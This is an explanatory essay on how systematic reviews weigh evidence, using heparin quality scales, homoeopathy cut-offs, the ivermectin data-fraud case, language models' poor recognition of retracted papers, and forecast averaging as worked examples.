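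GRADE makes these judgements visible but leaves reviewers to make them. Some set numerical thresholds. *Dietary Patterns and Cardiometabolic Outcomes in Diabetes*, for example, treats an effect as large if it at least halves or doubles the risk. The starting level is also a choice. *WHO/ILO work-related burden of disease and injury*, a protocol for reviews of physical strain at work, uses a related system in which observational evidence starts at "moderate". One serious concern lowers it to "low", while the same evidence would end at "very low" under GRADE.

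### Why Cochrane gave up summary scores

In the 1990s, reviewers often judged a trial's risk of bias by giving it a single score. The Jadad scale, for example, awards up to two points for randomisation, two for double blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment) and one for describing withdrawals. A perfectly randomised trial without blinding and a perfectly blinded trial without proper randomisation can both score three, although their different faults may distort their results by different amounts. Many scales also gave points for things unrelated to bias. *Quality of studies included* mentions credit for calculating in advance how many patients a trial needed, which affects its precision.

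In the risk-of-bias tool that Cochrane introduced in 2008, reviewers rate each item separately as low, unclear or high risk and give a reason, rather than adding up points. They check how researchers generated the random sequence, whether the next assignment was concealed from the people enrolling patients, and whether patients, staff and outcome assessors knew which treatment each patient received. They also look for missing data, selective reporting and other problems. In the 2019 version, a high risk in any one area makes the overall risk high, even if the trial does well in the others.

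*Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* (Reeves, Deeks and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, recommends judging observational studies by specific features of their design instead of relying on their labels. *Efficacy and safety of adding immune checkpoint inhibitors to standard chemotherapy*, a 2026 meta-analysis of cancer trials, still uses a summary score, classing a trial as high quality if it scores at least four on a modified Jadad scale.

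### Twenty-five scales, seventeen heparin trials

In the 1990s, surgeons had to choose between standard heparin and a newer form, low-molecular-weight heparin, to prevent blood clots after operations. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni and colleagues (1999) used 25 published quality scales to score 17 trials that compared the two drugs. For each scale, they divided the trials into high and low quality and pooled the results of each group separately.

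| Number of scales | Result in "high-quality" trials | Result in "low-quality" trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No significant difference | Newer heparin significantly better |
| 7 | Newer heparin significantly better | No significant difference |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

In the high-quality trials, the risk of a clot with the newer heparin ranged from 0.63 times the risk with standard heparin (95% interval 0.44 to 0.90) to 0.90 times (0.67 to 1.21), depending on the scale used to rate quality. A reviewer using only one scale could have reported either that the newer drug prevented more than a third of clots or that it might be no better. None of the scales made standard heparin look better in these trials, so the choice of scale changed the size and statistical significance of the newer drug's advantage but not its direction.

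Some of this instability comes from dividing 17 trials into smaller groups, where chance can easily decide which group reaches significance. The result shows that the scales could not reliably sort these trials, but quality may still matter. When Jüni and colleagues examined three features separately, they found that trials exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average if the people assessing outcomes knew which drug each patient had received. The confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%, so this is weak evidence. Concealing assignments and handling withdrawals properly had no significant association with the results.

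Later research did not settle which features matter. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) examined 276 trials and, according to *Quality of studies included*, found no association between effect estimates and double blinding or concealment. In *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000), Assendelft, Koes and colleagues objected that Jüni and colleagues had tested the 1991 version of a scale that Assendelft's group had since changed. The objection is fair, but it concerns only one of the 25 scales, and a better scale would still combine different kinds of faults into a single score.

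### From 110 homoeopathy trials to eight

Homoeopaths treat patients with substances that they often dilute until not even one molecule is likely to remain. An effect from such a remedy is very implausible, so positive trials of homoeopathy suggest how large an apparent benefit bias alone can produce. *Are the clinical effects of homoeopathy placebo effects?* (Shang et al., 2005) compared 110 placebo-controlled trials of homoeopathy with 110 trials of conventional medicine, matched by disorder and type of outcome. In both groups, smaller and lower-quality trials showed larger benefits.

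Shang and colleagues then kept only the trials with double blinding and adequate randomisation, 21 of homoeopathy and nine of conventional medicine. From these they selected the larger trials, eight and six respectively. In these, the pooled odds ratio was 0.88 for homoeopathy (0.65 to 1.19) and 0.58 for conventional medicine (0.39 to 0.85), where a figure below 1 favours the treatment. They concluded that the results were consistent with homoeopathy being a placebo.

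They gave no pooled figure for all 110 homoeopathy trials, as Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*. In *The conclusions on the effectiveness of homeopathy highly depend on the set of analyzed trials*, Lüdtke and Rutten (2008) started with the 21 better trials and removed them one at a time, smallest first, pooling the rest with a random-effects model at each step. The table shows some of the steps. The intervals for 14, five and two trials, and the odds ratio for 14, come from applying the same method to Lüdtke and Rutten's published results for individual trials.

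| Homoeopathy trials kept | Patients in the smallest trial kept | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.76 (0.59 to 0.99) |
| 14 | 67 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.96) |
| 8 (Shang and colleagues' choice) | 98 | 0.88 (0.66 to 1.18) |
| 5 | 162 | 0.91 (0.65 to 1.28) |
| 2 | 400 | 1.02 (0.58 to 1.80) |

Homoeopathy had a significant benefit in every analysis of 14 or more trials except the one with 17, and in none with fewer than 14. A trial of arnica for muscle soreness in 400 long-distance runners, in which placebo did better, also had a large influence. Without it, the odds ratio for the remaining seven large trials falls to 0.80, which is still not significant. If the minimum size also rises from 98 patients to 100, another unfavourable trial drops out and the odds ratio becomes 0.73 (0.59 to 0.91). Removing these two trials out of eight changes the p-value from 0.41 to 0.005.

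Lüdtke worked for a foundation that funds homoeopathy research, and Rutten is a homoeopathic doctor. Their arithmetic is sound, and they did not claim to have shown that homoeopathy works. They conceded that the odds ratios changed only moderately and that, from a Bayesian point of view, their figures mostly confirm the original analysis. An interval that ends at 0.96 will not persuade someone who starts out strongly doubting that such diluted remedies can work.

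### Who chose eight, and when?

Rutten and another critic, Stolper, suspected that Shang and colleagues had chosen the cut-off after seeing the results. Wilson replied in *Analysis of a re-analysis of a meta-analysis* (2017) that the original paper defined larger trials as the quarter with the smallest standard errors. This explains why the smallest homoeopathy trial kept had 98 patients, while the smallest conventional medicine trial kept had 146. The lower minimum for homoeopathy should have favoured it. Aust and Ernst (2018) also defended the narrowing as a normal check on whether an apparent benefit holds in the most reliable trials.

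In their *Reply to Wilson* (2017), Rutten and Stolper answered that "above the median size" would have been a simpler definition and would have given a significant benefit with 14 trials. They added that eight trials gave homoeopathy its worst result, but in Lüdtke and Rutten's analysis the odds ratio is less favourable with five trials and with two than with eight.

Wilson showed that Shang and colleagues stated the rule in their paper, but not that they had fixed it before they saw the data. According to Hamre and colleagues, the paper did not mention a protocol. There is no good evidence that Shang and colleagues manipulated the choice, but readers cannot rule it out.

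The comparison with conventional medicine is also weaker than it looks. Only one of the two odds ratios is significant, but a direct test of the difference between 0.88 and 0.58 gives a p-value of about 0.10. The main reasons to trust Shang and colleagues' conclusion are that the apparent benefit shrinks as trials get larger and that homoeopathy was very implausible to begin with, and neither reason depends on choosing eight trials.

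Hamre and colleagues compared six meta-analyses of homoeopathy and found that their standards for a high-quality trial differed widely. In the four that applied such a standard, between 6% and 29% of trials met it. Under the three criteria that Shang and colleagues appear to have used, 94% of the trials in another of the meta-analyses would have passed.

Hamre and colleagues also show how much room GRADE leaves for judgement. Several of them have ties to homoeopathy or anthroposophic medicine, and they rated the evidence for individually chosen remedies as high. They relied mainly on *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie, Lloyd and colleagues, 2014). Of the 32 trials eligible for that review, only one had a low risk of bias on all six standard items, and 19 had a high risk on at least one. Many reviewers would have lowered the rating for risk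 of bias alone.

Selecting studies can remove bias from the evidence, but the choice of criteria can also introduce bias. Someone who knows the trials' results can choose, even unintentionally, the definition of quality, the cut-off or the exceptions that lead to a preferred answer. Ten independent analyses of a useless treatment have a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level. The chance is lower if the analyses use overlapping subsets of the same trials, but it is still above 5%. A designer who sets a minimum quality score for a research agent's sources makes the same kind of choice, and users may never learn that a different minimum would have changed the report.

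### Ways to limit the freedom to choose

Reviewers can publish a protocol that fixes their criteria before they collect any results, as Mathie and colleagues did. This stops them from moving the cut-off later, but it works less well when they already know the literature. Rutten and Stolper point out that Egger, who directed the homoeopathy analysis, had published in 2001 on bias in an earlier set of homoeopathy trials. A reviewer's protocol also can't fix flaws in the trials themselves. BMJ's press release about a 2022 study, *Many unregistered published trials; main outcome changed in quarter of those registered*, describes homoeopathy researchers who never registered their trials or later changed the main outcome.

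Another remedy is to repeat the analysis under several cut-offs and report all the results, as Lüdtke and Rutten did, so readers can see whether the answer depends on the cut-off. The homoeopathy results look much more stable when readers compare the estimates and intervals instead of counting how many are significant.

Reviewers can also keep the weaker studies and model their bias. In meta-regression, they fit a line relating the trials' results to their standard errors, then use it to estimate the effect expected in a trial as precise as the largest ones. In a passage that EncycloSearch reproduces, Shang and colleagues used this method to predict an odds ratio of 0.96 for homoeopathy (0.73 to 1.25) and 0.67 for conventional medicine (0.48 to 0.91). Meta-regression uses all the trials and needs no cut-off for size, but the line is unstable when there are few trials. Lüdtke and Rutten found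 that it sloped in opposite directions for the four largest trials and the five largest. The method can also lead reviewers to mistake a real difference for bias, because researchers may run small trials where they expect large effects.

A more general model treats a flawed study's estimate as the true effect plus a bias plus noise. Suppose that, on the log odds scale, studies with a certain flaw are off by β on average, and that this bias varies between studies with variance κ². The analyst subtracts β from each flawed study and gives it the weight

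1/(v + κ²)

where v is the study's own variance. If v and κ² are both 0.04, the weight falls from 25 to 12.5, so the flawed study counts half as much as a sound one of the same size. Unlike a random-effects model, this adds variance only to the flawed studies.

The difficulty is estimating β and κ², which usually requires other meta-analyses that contain both sound and flawed studies. If β is wrong, the same error affects all the flawed studies. The modeller still makes choices, but records them as numbers that others can change.

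### Should weak studies count at all?

In 1977, the psychologists Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass pooled 375 studies of psychotherapy and found that clients ended up, on average, 0.68 standard deviations better off than people without therapy. Hans Eysenck, a long-standing critic of psychotherapy, replied in *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness* (1978) that combining good and bad studies produces a meaningless average. He argued that a large number of studies could not make up for a lack of proper controls.

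Glass thought that reviewers should test whether weak studies give different results before throwing them out. If studies with different weaknesses agree, their agreement is evidence, because separate errors would be unlikely to produce the same answer. This is a good reply to Eysenck's objection when the weaknesses differ. But if nearly all the studies share a fault, comparing the better ones with the worse ones will not reveal it, and the objection stands. Glass's test also needs enough studies, and the 17 heparin trials were too few to show clearly which faults mattered.

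Robert Slavin proposed a compromise for education research in 1986, which he called best-evidence synthesis. Reviewers should rely on the best studies available for each question and describe them in detail. If there are enough good randomised experiments, reviewers can leave out weaker studies, but if there are none, they should use the best of the weaker ones so that they can still give an answer. However, a standard that depends on the available studies is easy to adjust once their results are known. Slavin therefore required reviewers to state and justify their criteria in advance, which helps only if readers can check that they did.

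Some philosophers object to the ranking itself. John Worrall argues that randomisation does not guarantee balanced groups, because so many factors could affect the outcome that some will probably be unbalanced by chance in any one trial. Researchers can deliberately balance the factors they know about, and they can stop doctors from choosing who gets the treatment without needing random numbers to do it. The best answer comes from the statistician Stephen Senn, who says that a valid trial does not need perfect balance. Only the combined effect of all the factors on the outcome matters, and the trial's confidence interval already allows for chance differences in that effect. An observational study's confidence interval normally does not allow for the effect of doctors' choices.

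Nancy Cartwright's objection is that a good trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in it, but a doctor or government wants to know whether it will work elsewhere. With Jeremy Hardie, she describes a nutrition programme that succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and then failed in Bangladesh. It taught mothers how to feed their children, but in many Bangladeshi families the mothers did not control the food. Defenders of hierarchies can reply that observational studies face the same problem, and that GRADE lowers certainty when evidence is indirect. But GRADE does not identify which local conditions matter. To work that out, reviewers need to know about the place where the treatment will be used and how the treatment works, and this knowledge may come from sources that a hierarchy ranks low.

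Jacob Stegenga wants to abandon evidence hierarchies. He argues that a study's quality has many aspects that no single ranking can capture, that tools for rating quality disagree with one another, and that meta-analysts make so many choices that they can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The heparin and homoeopathy cases support him on all three points. The best reply to him is that a reviewer who weighs evidence without rules makes just as many choices, and nobody else can see them. This justifies using a ranking as a starting point that other information can overrule, but not as a filter that excludes every study below a certain level.

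To test how much it matters whether a study is randomised, Toews and colleagues combined 34 reviews that had compared randomised trials with observational studies of the same health questions. The main analysis in their 2024 Cochrane review covered 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies. The average ratio between the two kinds of estimate was 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15), where 1 would be perfect agreement. For drugs it was 1.12. When the observational studies had used propensity scores, a method of comparing patients who were about equally likely to receive the treatment, it was 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17).

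Observational studies can agree closely with trials on average and still be unreliable individually. In 10 of the 28 comparisons that Toews and colleagues could inspect individually, the two estimates probably pointed in opposite directions, although their intervals always overlapped. The review also estimates that the ratio for a new topic would probably fall between 0.81 and 1.44 (the 95% prediction interval). If observational studies find that a treatment reduces a risk to 0.80 times its usual level, trials could plausibly find anything from 0.65 to 1.15 times its usual level. Some of this variation comes from differences in patients and treatments rather than study design, and most of the underlying reviews had an unclear or high risk of bias.

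On the log scale, the prediction interval corresponds to a variance of about 0.02, close to that of LIMIT-2, the magnesium trial with 2,316 patients. By this rough measure, even a huge set of observational studies predicts the result of randomised trials only about as well as one trial of that size would. Leaving such studies out would waste information, but they should not outweigh a trial as large as ISIS-4.

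## Ivermectin for Covid-19: false data in pooled studies

Quality ratings and statistical weights assume that a study's report truthfully describes what its researchers did. This assumption was false for some research on ivermectin, a drug that doctors have long used against parasitic worms. Early meta-analyses found that it prevented most deaths from Covid-19, but the data file for the largest trial behind that finding contained many copied patient records.

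### A 75% fall in deaths

*Meta-analysis of randomized trials of ivermectin to treat SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Hill, Abdulamir and colleagues, January 2021) combined 18 randomised trials, six of which had enough deaths to analyse. In those six, 14 of the 658 patients who received ivermectin died (2.1%), compared with 57 of the 597 who did not (9.5%). The pooled risk ratio, the risk of death with ivermectin divided by the risk without it, was 0.25 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.52).

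Hill and colleagues had asked research teams for unpublished results to limit publication bias, the problem that misled doctors about magnesium. This was sensible, but it meant that only five of the 18 trials were published papers. Hill and colleagues wrote that the evidence was not yet strong enough to justify using ivermectin. According to NEJM Journal Watch (2022), Hill received repeated assurances that the data were sound.

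Open Forum Infectious Diseases published a larger version in July, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021). Across the 11 trials that reported deaths, the risk ratio for death was 0.44 (0.25 to 0.77), still a reduction of more than half.

### The Elgazzar data file

The largest trial in the January analysis came from Egypt. Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues had posted its results in November 2020 on Research Square, a website for papers that have not yet passed peer review. A later draft linked to what they described as their original data. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, obtained the file and asked specialists in research fraud to examine it.

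Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* reports that blocks of values in the trial's data were repeated from patient to patient, sometimes with one or two numbers changed. The repeated text included the misspelling "coguh". Four of the patients who died were 51-year-old men with almost identical initials and the same haemoglobin level, date of diagnosis and date of death. About half of all the deaths were duplicates. The paper reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate disease who received standard treatment, but the data file had none. Almost half of the patients who died did so before the trial's stated start date.

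Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, a day after Grftr News contacted it. Elgazzar's team had not answered the site's questions when it published its article.

By then about 30 other studies had cited the trial, and corrections to them came slowly. Cruciani and colleagues submitted an ivermectin review in August without knowing about the withdrawal, as they explained in a later *Correction*. Open Forum Infectious Diseases issued an expression of concern about Hill's paper on 9 August, but Retraction Watch's *ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021) notes that the paper did not yet link to the notice. Another review group, led by the ivermectin advocate Pierre Kory, reran its analysis without the Elgazzar trial and announced that little had changed. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* found that the group had also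 added three studies without saying so.

### The estimate before and after

In the revised version of the July paper, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021), Hill, Garratt and colleagues removed the Elgazzar trial and a Lebanese trial whose data file also seemed to contain duplicate patients. They left eight more trials with a high risk of bias out of the main analysis. The risk ratio rose to 0.90, and the apparent benefit was no longer significant. Hill's further analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), gave risk ratios of 0.96 for the trials with a low risk of bias and 0.08 for the Elgazzar trial alone.

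| Analysis of deaths | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| January 2021 preprint, six trials | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.52) |
| July 2021 paper, 11 trials | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Revised paper, without suspect and high-risk trials | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42) |
| 2022 analysis, low-risk trials only | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |

Removing Elgazzar accounts for only part of this change. Dropping it alone from the six trials in the January preprint raises the risk ratio from 0.25 to 0.34 (0.18 to 0.65), which would still be a remarkable benefit. Two of the other five trials had serious but more ordinary faults. Hashim's team in Iraq assigned patients by their date of enrolment, which lets staff predict who will get the drug, and in Niaee's Iranian trial the two groups differed markedly before treatment began. Dropping these two as well raises the risk ratio to 0.49 (0.20 to 1.21), so ordinary bias and apparent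 fraud had both made the drug look more effective. The three remaining trials are too small to show whether ivermectin helps.

### Why the weights gave no protection

The January preprint used a random-effects model, one of the two methods that gave different results for magnesium. Applying it to the published death counts reproduces the pooled result and gives these weights.

| Trial | Deaths with ivermectin | Deaths without | Risk ratio | Share of weight |
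|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okumus, Turkey | 6 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Niaee, Iran | 4 of 120 | 11 of 60 | 0.18 | 25% |
| Elgazzar, Egypt | 2 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 0.08 | 18% |
| Hashim, Iraq | 2 of 70 | 6 of 70 | 0.33 | 16% |
| Kirti, India | 0 of 55 | 4 of 57 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Mahmud, Bangladesh | 0 of 183 | 3 of 180 | 0.14 | 6% |

Elgazzar's trial had 18% of the weight but supplied 32% of the pooled effect on the log scale, because its effect was so large. The formula for the weights would give the same result whether or not the patients existed, because the variance is calculated from the reported numbers of deaths and patients, which anyone who invents a trial can choose.

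Elgazzar's trial would have gained more weight if its false data had shown a smaller benefit. With only two deaths in the ivermectin group, the variance of its log risk ratio was about 0.53. If the paper had reported 12 deaths, a halving of the risk, the variance would have been 0.115, and the trial's share of the weight in a fixed-effect analysis would have risen from 15% to 46%.

The trial also did not stand out from the others. All six trials favoured ivermectin, and the usual check for heterogeneity gives 7.5, compared with about 5 from noise alone. A reader could easily have taken the agreement as confirmation.

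Hill and colleagues assessed the risk of bias and rated Elgazzar's evidence "limited", partly because the people interpreting the results knew who had received the drug. The rating did not affect the trial's weight. Using the ratings more strictly would have removed Elgazzar's trial, but only because the paper described its methods badly. The same assessment rated Niaee's trial "fair", and someone who fabricates a trial can describe perfect randomisation if they know the checklist.

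### What larger trials found

Three large trials then tested ivermectin in people who were ill at home. In TOGETHER, a trial of 1,358 patients in Brazil published in 2022, 14.7% of those on ivermectin needed hospital admission or a long emergency visit, compared with 16.3% on placebo (risk ratio 0.90, 0.70 to 1.16). In the American trial ACTIV-6, 1,591 patients took a median of 12 days to recover with ivermectin and 13 with placebo, a difference that chance could explain. A second comparison at a higher dose also found no difference.

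The British trial PRINCIPLE found a somewhat different result in 2024. Patients on ivermectin reported recovering about two days sooner, but the improvement was smaller than the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful, and hospital admissions and deaths did not fall. The patients knew what they were taking, so expectation may explain some of the faster recovery.

Few people died in these three trials, so they provide little direct evidence about deaths. In hospital patients, REMAP-CAP found that ivermectin was unlikely to help, according to Critical Care Reviews' *the last drop*. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 40 trials, estimates a risk ratio for death of 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18) after excluding trials with a high risk of bias. That range is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the 75% or 56% reductions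 reported in 2021.

Some of the early benefit may still have been real. Ivermectin kills Strongyloides, a parasitic worm that can become deadly when patients take steroids, which doctors often prescribe for severe Covid-19. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* left out trials suspected of fraud and found, in the remaining 12, that the effect on deaths depended on how common the worm was in the region. This evidence is only suggestive because the analysis compares regions, not infected and uninfected patients, but it is a reason not to assume that every surprising trial result is false.

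### Looking at the patients behind the averages

In a 2021 letter to Nature Medicine, Lawrence and four colleagues proposed that reviewers should request the individual patient data, the file with one row per patient, for every trial they pool. According to the press release on Scimex, reviewers should leave out any trial whose data they cannot see. Chemistry World quotes Kyle Sheldrick, who signed the letter, as saying that meta-analysis is broken "because we take individual trials on trust". In the text that Medical Brief reprinted, the group acknowledged that its proposal would overturn decades of accepted practice.

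The rule would have caught both trials that Hill removed for suspect data, because copied rows, which can't be seen in an average, are obvious in the file. It would not have caught the problem with Hashim's method of assigning patients, and it could miss a careful forgery with no copied rows.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, had already measured how much reviewers miss without individual patient data. He examined 526 trials submitted to the journal Anaesthesia from 2017 to 2020. He had patient data for 153 of them, and judged that 44% of these contained false data and that 26% were so badly affected that he called them "zombies". For the 373 trials where he had only summaries, the figures were 2% and 1%. The journal partly targeted trials that looked suspicious or came from certain countries when it requested patient data, so 44% is not an estimate for medicine as a whole. The figures also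 rest on one man's judgement. Still, selection is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap, so finding no problems in a trial's summary is weak evidence that its data are real.

Requiring patient data excludes many honest trials, because their researchers cannot or will not share it. Suppose there are twenty equally large trials of a useless drug, each with a variance of 0.2 on the log scale, and one is fabricated with an effect as large as Elgazzar's. Averaging all twenty gives a risk ratio of about 0.88 and a mean squared error of about 0.026. If only six honest trials share their data, averaging those six gives a slightly larger error of 0.033. With two fabricated trials among the twenty, the error of the full average rises to about 0.07, and requiring the data is clearly better. Whether to require it therefore depends on how common fraud is in a field, which reviewers can hardly know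 before they have examined some of the data.

INSPECT-SR, a tool that Jack Wilkinson and colleagues developed for systematic reviewers, is less demanding. Reviewers look for retractions and other notices about a trial, then check its registration and ethics approval, its text and figures, and whether its reported results are possible. Elgazzar's paper would have failed several of these checks without anyone opening the data file. The team registered the trial only after finishing it, copied most of the introduction from other sources, and reported mathematically impossible standard deviations.

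Honest trials fail some of these checks too, because late registration is common. In a pilot with a longer list of checks, assessors had some concerns about 25% of 95 trials from Cochrane reviews and serious concerns about another 6%. Removing both groups would have left 22% of the meta-analyses with no trials, but the pilot covered only meta-analyses with five trials or fewer, which are the most likely to lose all their trials.

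Cochrane's reviewers also lost precision when they updated their own ivermectin review in 2022. They dropped seven of the 14 trials in the earlier version, six of them because nobody had registered them in advance. That left the main analysis of deaths among hospital patients with three trials, 230 patients and 14 deaths, which were too few to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm. Hooper and Henderson, who believe that the drug works, object in *Reconsidering Ivermectin* that the reviewers were too selective. They are right about the lost precision, but the discarded trials would not necessarily have given a better answer.

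### Whether AI systems notice retractions

A research agent that summarises medical studies needs at least to recognise retracted ones. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three language models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they had to rely on their training. The test should have been easy, because the articles had attracted wide attention online and had all been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

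OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the 161 retracted articles, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong, and some models produced detailed but fictitious retraction notices. Counting every article flagged by at least one model raises the share only to 22% (36 articles), because the models tended to miss the same ones.

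In a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of usable answers. Thelwall concludes that users can safely ignore mistaken claims of retraction, but they cannot tell in advance which claims are mistaken. The models flagged retracted articles more than a hundred times as often as sound ones, so a flag is a good reason to look the article up, though a model's assurance that an article has not been retracted is almost no evidence that it hasn't.

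The models were no better at judging articles on their merits. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the methods, they reported errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. An agent that excluded every article with a reported error would discard most of them.

An earlier study, published by Thelwall and colleagues in 2025, was closer to ordinary use. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 articles, 30 times each. Most of the articles had been retracted, and there were other concerns about the rest. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When they asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, it leaned towards yes about two thirds of the time.

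An agent with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted, but it may not do so. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools that search the literature questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. The test was small, and the products have since changed. Consensus did better after adding retraction data.

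Checking whether a paper has been retracted would still not be enough for ivermectin. PubMed's entry for *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021) has the corrected risk ratio of 0.90 and the label "Retracted Publication". Epistemonikos, a database of systematic reviews, gives the original 0.44 in its entry with the same title. An agent that discarded everything labeled as retracted could lose the corrected figure and keep the wrong one. Other meta-analyses that included Elgazzar's trial may have no label, so the agent has to check the trials in each one.

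## Economic forecasters: averaging everyone or only the best

Inflation forecasts can be checked against the actual figure, which comes out on a known date. Ivermectin trials can't be checked this way because nobody knows exactly how the drug affects the risk of death, so arguments about which trials to pool can go on for years. Forecasters' track records allow a direct comparison between averaging everyone and trusting only the best, and they show whether the best forecasters in one period are still the best in the next.

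The most accurate forecasters in one period often aren't the most accurate in the next. In January 2006 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of its panel of about 50 economists over the previous six months. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports that over the next six months Sohn ranked 34th on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation.

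### Why an average beats a typical forecaster

Suppose three economists forecast inflation of 2%, 3% and 7%, and it turns out to be 5%. Their squared errors are 9, 4 and 4, a mean of 5.67. The average forecast is 4%, which has a squared error of only 1. The gap of 4.67 equals the diversity of the forecasts, meaning their mean squared distance from their own average. This is true of any set of forecasts:

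squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error. Averaging helps most when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the third economist had said 4% instead of 7%, all three would have been too low. The average would then have been 3%, with a squared error of 4, and the economist who said 4% would have beaten it.

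Adding diversity can make the average less accurate. A fourth forecast of 16% would raise diversity from 4.67 to 30.5, but it would raise the mean squared error of the individual forecasts by more, from 5.67 to 34.5, so the squared error of the average would rise from 1 to 4.

Most people underestimate how much averaging reduces error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five people whose forecasts of film attendance were off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. Sixty-seven of the adults expected the average of all five forecasts to be off by 30. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it would be off by about 15. The best forecaster would still be more accurate, but only someone who knew which forecaster that was could benefit from this.

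### Everyone, the best one or the best few

Mannes and colleagues tested a compromise in which they ranked judges by past accuracy and averaged the top few. They used 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated things such as temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 six-month-ahead forecasts of six US economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009.

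For each new question, they ranked the judges either on the previous question alone or on their whole record. For economists, the whole-record ranking gave more weight to recent periods. The table gives each strategy's error as a share of the average judge's error. The figures for the best few judges are averages over groups of two to ten.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
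|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Single best judge on the previous question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Single best judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Best few on the previous question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Best few on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

In both kinds of data, trusting the single best judge was worse than averaging everyone, however the judges were ranked. Averaging the best few always beat trusting the single best, but its advantage over averaging everyone was smaller. Of the four comparisons with averaging everyone, only the one for economists ranked on the previous survey was statistically significant.

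The size of the group mattered too. Among the economists, the top three from the previous survey were enough to beat the full panel. In the laboratory data, when Mannes and colleagues picked people by their accuracy on one previous question, no group beat the whole crowd, but groups of seven picked by their accuracy over the whole record narrowly did.

The published version of this research, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extends the test to 90 data sets and recommends averaging about five judges, which it calls a select crowd. Averaging five reduces the risk from a poor ranking, which can easily put the wrong person first but will probably still put several good judges in the top five. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, likewise found that they could pick small groups of fantasy football players in advance that beat the larger crowd.

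The gains from averaging only the best forecasters can be small, though. In another of the 2012 experiments, 80 students used 11 economists' forecasts of a US interest rate over 24 surveys. Averaging all 11 gave a typical error of 0.48 percentage points. Always averaging the top two from the previous survey would have given 0.51, the top three 0.47 and the top six 0.46. Only 16 of the students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11.

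### Spread of ability and correlation of errors

Whether averaging only the best forecasters is more accurate than averaging everyone depends on how much the forecasters differ in ability and how correlated their errors are. Suppose there are twenty unbiased forecasters, five of them better than the rest. In the table, "similar" means that the standard deviation of errors is 8 for the five and 10 for the other fifteen, and "different" means that it is 5 and 15. The other columns give mean squared errors.

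| Ability | Correlation of errors | All twenty | Best five | One of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 64 |
| Similar | 0.6 | 56 | 43.5 | 64 |
| Different | 0 | 8.8 | 5 | 25 |
| Different | 0.6 | 97 | 17 | 25 |

Averaging everyone is more accurate than averaging only the best forecasters only when all of them are about equally good and their errors are independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging twenty equally good forecasters would reduce noise as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, and averaging five would reduce it as much as averaging 1.5. Dropping fifteen weaker forecasters therefore adds almost no noise and removes their larger errors.

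Economists read the same official statistics and often use similar models. This probably explains why averaging everyone cut the typical error by only 21% in the economic data, compared with 37% in the laboratory, and why selecting a few economists worked even with a very short track record.

The table assumes that someone knows who the best five are. If the ranking is no better than a random pick, the five's error in the third row is 35 on average, four times that of the full twenty. The case for a select crowd therefore depends on how well past accuracy predicts future accuracy.

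### The forecast combination puzzle

A select crowd gives some forecasters equal weight and the rest none. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to do better. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the weight on the first that minimises the error of the combination is

(s₂² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

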